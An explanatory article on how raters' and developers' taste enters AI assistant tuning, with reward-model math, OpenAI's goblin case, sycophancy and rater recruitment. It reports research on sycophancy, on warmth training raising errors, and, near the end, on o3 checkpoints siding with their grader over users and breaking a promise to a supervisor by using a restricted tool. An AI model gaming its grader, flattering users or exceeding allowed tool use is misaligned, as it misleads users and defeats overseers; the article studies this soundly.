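# How evaluators' personal taste can bias the tuning of AI assistants, and how to audit for it

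## What is an evaluator's taste, and where does it enter an assistant's training?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that can only continue a text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training or tuning, much of which relies on judgements about which of several answers is better. The evaluators who make these judgements include hired raters, users, developers and other AI models. An evaluator may prefer an answer because it is correct, useful or safe, but may also simply like the way it reads. Taste is an evaluator's liking for a manner of answering (its tone, length, layout, humour or warmth) that doesn't come from the answer being correct, useful or safe.

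Tuning requires some taste. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert observes that developers use preferences where no right answer exists, for instance to decide which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. But the same preference data also teaches the model how to answer questions about medicine and tax.

### From example answers to preference data

Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, shows what tuning changes by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush, then continues with off-topic text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. A tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

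*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that later assistants built on. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers for InstructGPT, and the resulting training set had about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI now takes its "ideal responses" from existing models as well as from people, but somebody still decides what an ideal response looks like. Two writers can answer a question about sleep equally well, one in a single sentence and the other under four headings, and the model will learn to imitate whichever answer is in the training set.

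Developers make choices when they discard training examples as well as when they write them. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, developers strip stock phrases such as "Certainly" out of training data. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes hand-selected samples that the developers mixed into a later stage of training to keep the model from forgetting good material.

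Someone also has to choose the prompts. OpenAI asked its contractors to invent tasks for the first InstructGPT models because few customers were sending instructions yet. Lambert reports in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that writing prompts is now one of the main uses of paid human work, and that the prompts set the range of topics the model trains on. A developer who tests a model on short stories will notice different faults from one who tests it on spreadsheet formulas.

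The next stage collects preference data, which consist of a prompt, two or more answers, and the rater's choice among them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Some rating forms offer five points with a tie in the middle, but the one Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had eight points and no tie, so the rater had to lean one way. On a form like this, a rater who finds no difference in substance between two answers must choose on some other ground, most obviously their manner. The choice shows only that the rater picked one answer over the other, and both may be wrong.

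Raters work from guidelines, and the wording of those guidelines depends partly on the writer's taste. Someone who writes that answers should be "engaging" or "natural" has a particular sort of answer in mind. The developer and the company supplying the raters agree on the guidelines, and outsiders normally never see them.

A guideline can also steer an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a human rater. For open-ended tasks, Moonshot had Kimi K2 rank its own answers against several sets of rubrics. One set states the fundamental values the developers want in the assistant, another guards against tricks that earn reward without improving the answer, and the company's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trained the judge on a mix of open-source and in-house preference data. A developer's taste could therefore reach the model through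 both the wording of the rubrics and the comparisons that taught the judge how to apply them. Moonshot keeps retraining the judge on tasks with checkable answers to anchor its more subjective verdicts. This seems sensible, but those tasks provide little information about matters of taste, such as whether an apology is too effusive.

### How comparisons become scores

Preference data is a heap of separate choices, and further training needs a number. Developers therefore train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

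P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that raters choose A. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. If A scores 0.2 more than B, then e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, and 1 / 1.82 is about 0.55, so the predicted probability is about 55%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

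Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers that differ only in layout and pick the bulleted version 55 times. The best-fitting score for the bulleted version is then about 0.2 higher than for the other version.

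The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so further training rewards a gap of 0.2 equally whether it comes from a small factual slip or from bullet points. Similarly, a 55% preference for bullets could mean that everyone on the panel leans slightly towards them, or that 55 people always want them and 45 never do. According to Lambert, a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

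### Reinforcement learning, evaluation and release

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published Model Spec, and whether users like them, and says that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. No experiment can settle by itself how much being liked should count against being thorough, so a person has to pick a weight and look at the results.

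Taste has less influence where a program can check the answer, as with a unit test or a sum. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and training on verifiable rewards teaches judgement against a program. The division is less clear in practice. Kimi K2, for example, judged its own answers against rubrics during training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation even as verifiable rewards spread.

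Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs test sets and safety evaluations, tries the model on a small share of users, and holds vibe checks. In these informal trials, staff talk with the model and report how it feels. The company acknowledges "an element of judgment and taste" in the vibe checks. Someone then decides whether the model is ready.

Developers repeat these stages. They collect new comparisons on the latest model and train again, and answers from one model become examples for the next. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced frequent goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. It later found many answers mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a newer model that never offered that personality, so a preference introduced through a reward had carried over into example answers.

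### Taste, error, value and design goal

Errors, values and declared design goals can produce the same mark on a rating form as taste. A rater who misjudges a fact makes an error, and better information would change the verdict. A rater who holds that something is right or wrong expresses a value. For example, one rater may reject advice on physically disciplining a pet, whatever its tone, because hitting animals is wrong. A declared design goal is a manner of answering that the developer says it has chosen. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2024 that it was training Claude 3 towards curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Developers still rely on feel after declaring a goal, since Anthropic's researchers had to inspect how each trait changed the model, but outsiders can compare the model with the stated goal. Lambert makes this case for OpenAI's Model Spec, which he says helps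 users tell an intended behaviour from a side effect of training.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bears on how often taste is involved when raters disagree. It examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting slight preferences, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

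| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One disagreement over aesthetic taste was about two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and it is hard to imagine how either preference could be mistaken. Style clearly accounts for much of the disagreement. The percentages are less precise than they look, however, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the causes independently (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table also covers only personal taste, in which one rater differs from the others, because taste shared by the whole panel produces no disagreement to classify.

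Some ratings don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real attitude to report. A preference should count as taste only if it recurs when the same person sees the same material. They also note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Those raters disagree about what they are being asked to rate, and a clearer guideline might bring their ratings closer together without changing anyone's taste.

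### Three cases

A rater who likes bullet points may prefer them in a recipe because they help a cook find the next step, which is a judgement about usefulness. If the rater also prefers them in a letter of condolence, usefulness no longer explains the choice. We can separate taste from usefulness by checking whether the preference persists where the layout doesn't help the reader. Ordinary pairs of answers rarely allow such a clear test. The *RLHF Book* illustrates format with two answers on sleeping better, one plain and one with bold labels and lists, but the formatted answer also contains more advice, including a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem lasts. A rater who picked it might be responding to the lists, the advice or both.

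A rater who rejects a confident answer because it is false is judging correctness, even if the tone also irritates them. They would be showing taste if they marked down a true answer for sounding equally sure. Taste can also contribute to factual mistakes, as when a rater who likes polished writing believes a false statement because it is well put. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a tendency to prefer fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data.

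The hardest case is the developer who dislikes exclamation marks and writes a rule against them into the guidelines. Raters who have no feelings about punctuation will then enforce the developer's taste, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality. Much depends on how the rule is worded. "Our assistant writes in a restrained style, without exclamation marks" states a design goal that a colleague can dispute, whereas "Good answers do not use exclamation marks" presents the same dislike as a standard of quality.

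An automatic method can also produce such a rule. *GrowLoop* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversation, reproduces a rubric that one such method generated from seed data. Its first criterion favours the answer that "avoids emotional language and exclamation marks", and its last favours the one that does not invent autobiographical stories. The rubric lists all eight criteria together, without distinguishing matters of style from matters of honesty.

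### When taste becomes taste bias

Taste becomes taste bias when nobody has declared it as a goal, nobody has shown that the people the assistant serves share it, and it changes an outcome in training or evaluation.

Under the condition about sharing, the developer has to show that users share the evaluators' taste. Agreement among raters isn't enough, since a panel can be unlike the public, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT followed the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". The evidence has to come from the people who use the assistant, and it may differ by task, because a reader who wants detail on a legal question may find the same detail tiresome in small talk. If users dislike exclamation marks as much as the developer does, the rule against them serves users even if it began as the developer's own taste.

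The outcome can be as small as a different answer marked as chosen or a higher score for one layout, or as large as the release of one model instead of another. If other raters' dislike of bullets exactly offsets one rater's fondness for them, the scores don't change, and the fondness remains taste. If most of the panel likes bullets, their preference moves the reward model by the 0.2 in the worked example. This is taste bias when the guideline doesn't mention layout and there is no evidence that users want bullets.

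## How does a slight preference become a habit of the model?

If the panel prefers bullets only 55% of the time, an assistant that put bullets in 55% of its answers would reflect the panel fairly well. Reinforcement learning can make the assistant use bullets much more often than that, because they add the same 0.2 to the score of almost any answer.

### From a score to a share of answers

A simple model splits the score into two parts:

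r = q + w·f

Suppose an answer's score is q + wf, where q is the part that comes from quality, f is 1 if the answer has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that the raters' taste gives the feature. When two answers are equally good and only one has the feature, q cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the probability that raters pick the one with the feature is σ(w). A 55% preference therefore means w = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and a 60% preference means w = ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

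Developers usually restrain the pursuit of r by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers it used to write rarely. The number β sets the price of drifting.

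*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. Differentiate the objective with respect to each π(y), add a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero. This gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If answers with and without the feature are equally good, q contributes equally to both factors, so training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(w/β).

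### A worked example

Suppose the feature appears in 10% of the starting model's answers, which is odds of 1 to 9, and β is 0.1. If raters favour the feature 55% to 45%, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds become 7.4 to 9, so the feature appears in about 45% of answers. If raters favour it 60% to 40%, tuning multiplies the original odds by about 58, and the feature appears in about 86% of answers.

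The jump is large because exp(w) is the raters' odds, and dividing w by a β of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. Odds of 1.22 become 7.4, and odds of 1.5 become 58. The same calculation works for other preferences and starting points.

| Raters who choose the feature | Factor on the odds | Share after training, from 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.13 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 12% |
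| 50% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 52% | 2.2 | 2.2% | 20% | 69% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| 60% | 58 | 37% | 86% | 98% |

A mild dislike works just as strongly in the other direction, and nearly removes a feature that 45% of raters would have chosen.

With a β of 1 and a starting share of 50%, a 55% preference would produce the feature in exactly 55% of answers. A smaller β would exaggerate the majority's preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty at all (a β of 0), the model would give only what the majority prefers. If 55 out of 100 people always want bullets and the other 45 never do, those 45 would then get bullets every time.

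Taste can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose answers with the feature are slightly worse, with a q lower by 0.1. Raters indifferent to the feature would choose the better answer about 52.5% of the time, and training on their choices would cut the feature from 10% of answers to 4%. If raters instead have a taste for the feature that adds 0.2, the worse answers score 0.1 higher than the better ones, and training raises their share from 10% to 23%.

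### What the example leaves out

The formula describes the result that training approaches if it runs to completion with a perfectly fitted reward model. Real runs stop earlier, and real reward models learn from limited data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models tend to rely on style features more than people do, so the fitted w may exceed the raters' own. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling both β and every score leaves the result unchanged. Developers also combine several reward signals, so a feature's advantage in one signal may matter less than it does in the formula.

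The example also gives the feature the same weight for every prompt, although raters may like bullets in a recipe and dislike them in a condolence letter. It also assumes that raters' taste stays the same as the model changes. Raters who enjoy a joke in one answer out of ten may find it annoying in every second answer, and new comparisons would then favor fewer jokes. If their taste does stay the same, each further round of tuning makes the feature more common. A second round that starts from the model with the feature in 45% of its answers and applies the same 55% preference raises that share to about 86%, roughly the same as a single round with a 60% preference.

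Nobody knows how large these shifts are in commercial training. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same formulas to raters whose stressful working conditions might alter what they like. In one illustration, strain affects a fifth of the judgements and shifts each by 15 percentage points. The panel's overall preference then moves from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a w of about 0.12. At a β of 0.1, that would raise a feature from 10% of answers to 27%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help, because averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers to show the mechanism, and say that the real size of the effect still needs to be measured.

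Experiments support the first half of the mechanism, in which training picks up a taste that the raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sixty simulated raters judged answers signed with names associated with a gender or race, and the researchers gave the raters known biases towards some of the names. The starting model used each group of names equally often, so any imbalance after training had to come from the comparisons. A second test used real raters' preferences about length and formatting. Every model tested took up the raters' bias in every setting.

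### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI published an account of one such habit in a commercial product, ChatGPT's use of goblin metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

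The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) described a playful and wise mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

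The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. In the formula, this means creature words had a positive w in those datasets, though OpenAI doesn't state how large it was.

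Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt throughout training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could keep the habit growing. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often during training. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model starts with the habit. In the formula, this raises π₀, the share at which the next round of training starts. The goblins and gremlins that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data fit this description, as do the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons it found in a further search. That search also turned up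 frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

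OpenAI's investigation documents a deliberate preference for playfulness, which the company turned into a reward with an unforeseen side effect. The company doesn't say that anyone there liked goblins. It says that it rewarded creature metaphors unknowingly, and it doesn't explain why the reward scored them so well. Playfulness was a declared design goal for people who chose the Nerdy personality, but nobody had declared goblins a goal for everyone else. There is direct evidence that the reward favored creature metaphors, since OpenAI compared scores on the same tasks. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because the company doesn't report training a model without the reused answers to see whether the goblins went away.

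Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in two small open models to study how it spreads. They trained the models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", each time under a different system prompt, then tested them under other prompts. How far the habit spread depended on how closely the training prompt resembled the model's default persona, which they measured from its internal activations. After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the habit was largely confined to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

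Despite the apparent conflict, this result may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread beyond a distinctive persona, because OpenAI measured proportional growth. If mentions triple from 10% to 30% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it, both rates have grown by the same proportion, but the gap between them has widened. Across millions of conversations, users would notice both increases. The comparison is loose, however, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples, whereas OpenAI's models acquired it from a reward.

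They also tested a possible remedy, a second penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original ones when no system prompt is present. With it, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to under 5%, while the habit remained as strong under the prompt used in training. This would help a developer who wants a playful persona and an unchanged default assistant.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the context calls for. It reviews research on words such as "delve" and "intricate", which became conspicuously common in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models point to preference training as a plausible cause, but an exploratory study with human raters did not settle how it happens. A habit that looks like evaluators' taste, amplified by training, may instead have come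 from the text the model first learned from.

### When a lean towards agreement becomes sycophancy

Goblins were mostly a nuisance, but the consequences are more serious when the feature is agreement with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse.

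They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. The formula for the trained model then gives

change in the share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

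where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The bullet-point example is a special case. With p at 0.1, m₁ at 7.4 and m₀ at 1, the change is 0.09 × 6.4 / 1.64, or 0.35, which takes the feature from 10% to 45%.

The direction of the change depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. Its size also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. Training therefore has very little agreement to amplify if the model reliably corrects a mistake, and the risk is greatest when the model sometimes corrects the mistake and sometimes agrees with it.

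When training is gentle, comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Under strong training, the exponential gives the highest rewards much more weight, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average. A check of average rewards could miss this.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of their choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This sign can differ from the result of counting which side wins more often. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them by 55% to 45%, which contributes 9 × 0.2, or 1.8, to the total log-odds. The tenth correction is much better, and only 10% of raters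 choose the agreeing answer over it, which contributes −2.2. The total is negative, so the corrections have the higher average reward, although the agreeing answer won nine comparisons out of ten.

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user as a matter of taste, because agreement can feel more supportive, or by mistake, because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. They haven't tested this.

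Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or an "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The reward models therefore favoured correction most of the time, but on a substantial minority of prompts they would reward an assistant in training for endorsing the user's mistake.

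To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the main point of the theory, since the same selection procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on the gap.

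They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase in such agreement is β·ln(m₁/m₀). In the bullet-point example this equals 0.2, the same weight that taste had added. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably during training, which is difficult because agreement is often implicit. A model trained against a faulty detector may also learn to exploit its faults.

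### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

Features often occur together, so training that increases one can increase others too. Writing the score as q + w·f leaves this out. Suppose 20% of a model's warm answers contain an error that raters miss, compared with 10% of its other answers. Training that raises the share of warm answers from 10% to 45% then raises the overall error rate from 11% to 14.5%, even though nobody rewarded errors.

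In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making models warmer also makes them less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself.

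The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates started between 4% and 35% and rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 4.9 points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The 7.4-point average on plain questions is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

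Several controls suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, the increase was still 7 points. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen little wrong. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

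The experiment supports the narrow point that training a model to have a pleasant trait can change it in other ways, even when the training examples are meant to keep the facts intact. It used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show raters' taste passing through a reward model. The researchers suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations from which models learn, so training a model towards one moves it away from the other. They also caution that "warm" and "cold" rewrites may differ in more than warmth, and that commercial training is more elaborate than theirs.

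The side effects of warmth training may depend on how developers build the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no change in how often their models refused plainly harmful requests, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They reduced the problem by rewriting the user's side of the conversation to be disagreeable and pairing it with warm, calming replies. These examples show warmth without compliance, which ordinary friendly conversations rarely do.

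### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all these cases, training rewards particular features of answers. A capable model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They studied models saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

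A model that serves users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as users and the grader want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies follow the grader, their coding styles will diverge. Teaching the model only about the grader wouldn't have worked, because it might have adopted the grader's style on the assumption that users wanted it too.

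The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks and two equivalent ways of building a list. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little from earlier to later versions. The trend was therefore specific to the grader, although its strength varied between evaluations.

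In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

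These were coding tasks, and the models were intermediate versions that had not gone through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of task they tested, and suggest that a chat model might attend to its grader most in conversation.

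If the tendency does extend that far, a grader's quirks can enter the model by another route. Under the formula, a feature becomes more common because answers that contain it score higher, so the model has to produce the feature during training before the reward can reinforce it. Højmark and colleagues' models changed their coding style without being rewarded for it, after training on documents about what a grader likes. A model with this tendency could infer an AI judge's bias against exclamation marks from a rubric or a few scores, adopt it, and apply it to kinds of answers that the judge never graded. It could also adopt a bias that it had wrongly attributed to the judge. Removing the quirk from the reward might then not be enough, because the model would keep acting on what it had learned to expect of its grader until further training changed that expectation.

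## Whose taste reaches the model?

Training can turn a preference shown in 55% of comparisons into a habit that appears in most answers, so it matters whose preference it was. The judgements come from hired raters, users, AI judges and developers. Developers' impressions count most at release.

### Hired raters

OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave the candidates a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues checked how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also graded the candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cut-offs were 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

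Testing how often raters agree with the researchers catches careless raters, but it can also select for the researchers' taste. Suppose the researchers like bullets, and their test has 100 pairs of answers, of which 80 differ in quality and 20 differ only in layout. Two candidates each match the researchers on 68 of the quality pairs. One also likes bullets, matches on 16 of the layout pairs and scores 84. The other prefers plain paragraphs, matches on 4 and scores 72. A cut-off of 75 would exclude the second candidate, who judges quality as well as the first.

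It's unclear how much this affected InstructGPT. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. The researchers also split the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the panel. It could have been good judgement or shared taste, and researchers can't tell which by testing on more people from the same labour market.

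Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a survey about themselves. Three quarters of those 19 were under 35, and about nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, each with about four people (22%).

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They also named OpenAI's customers, whose prompts they used and who had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Their instructions for the final evaluations invited raters to use their own taste in borderline cases by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

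The researchers' instruction to reward humility about uncertain things may also have had an unintended effect. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

Others besides OpenAI have also screened raters for agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement among raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. It also describes a project that started with a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts and gradually enlarged the group. If the experts have a taste of their own, this procedure could spread it to every new member.

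For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, the researchers instead recruited for variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe hiring 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, paying $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The raters completed training and attention tests, and people checked their written explanations for their choices. A rater can pass an attention test without sharing the researchers' preferences. The researchers also built a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, though everyone in it still came from a data-labelling platform.

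The paper compares the dataset with two earlier ones, Anthropic's HH (for "helpful and harmless") and PRISM, an academic dataset about values. Dividing the number of comparisons by the number of raters gives the average number each person contributed.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Raters in balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 473, in two countries |
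| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 2,215, in five countries |

A small panel gives each person's taste more weight. Suppose ten raters always choose bullets, everyone else is indifferent, and all do the same amount of work. On a panel of 115, those ten move the overall preference for bullets from 50% to 54.3%, close to the 55% in the earlier example. On a panel of 3,603, they move it to 50.1%. If most of the panel shares a taste, adding members reduces the bias only if the new members' taste differs.

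To find out how much people differ, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers differed in the values behind them. Some sets contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted security with self-expression. The fourth was the default reply of a Llama model.

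In every country, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. One or two raters per country would therefore represent their compatriots poorly, however many countries a developer recruits in. The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English answers almost all favoured secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of the participants' positions.

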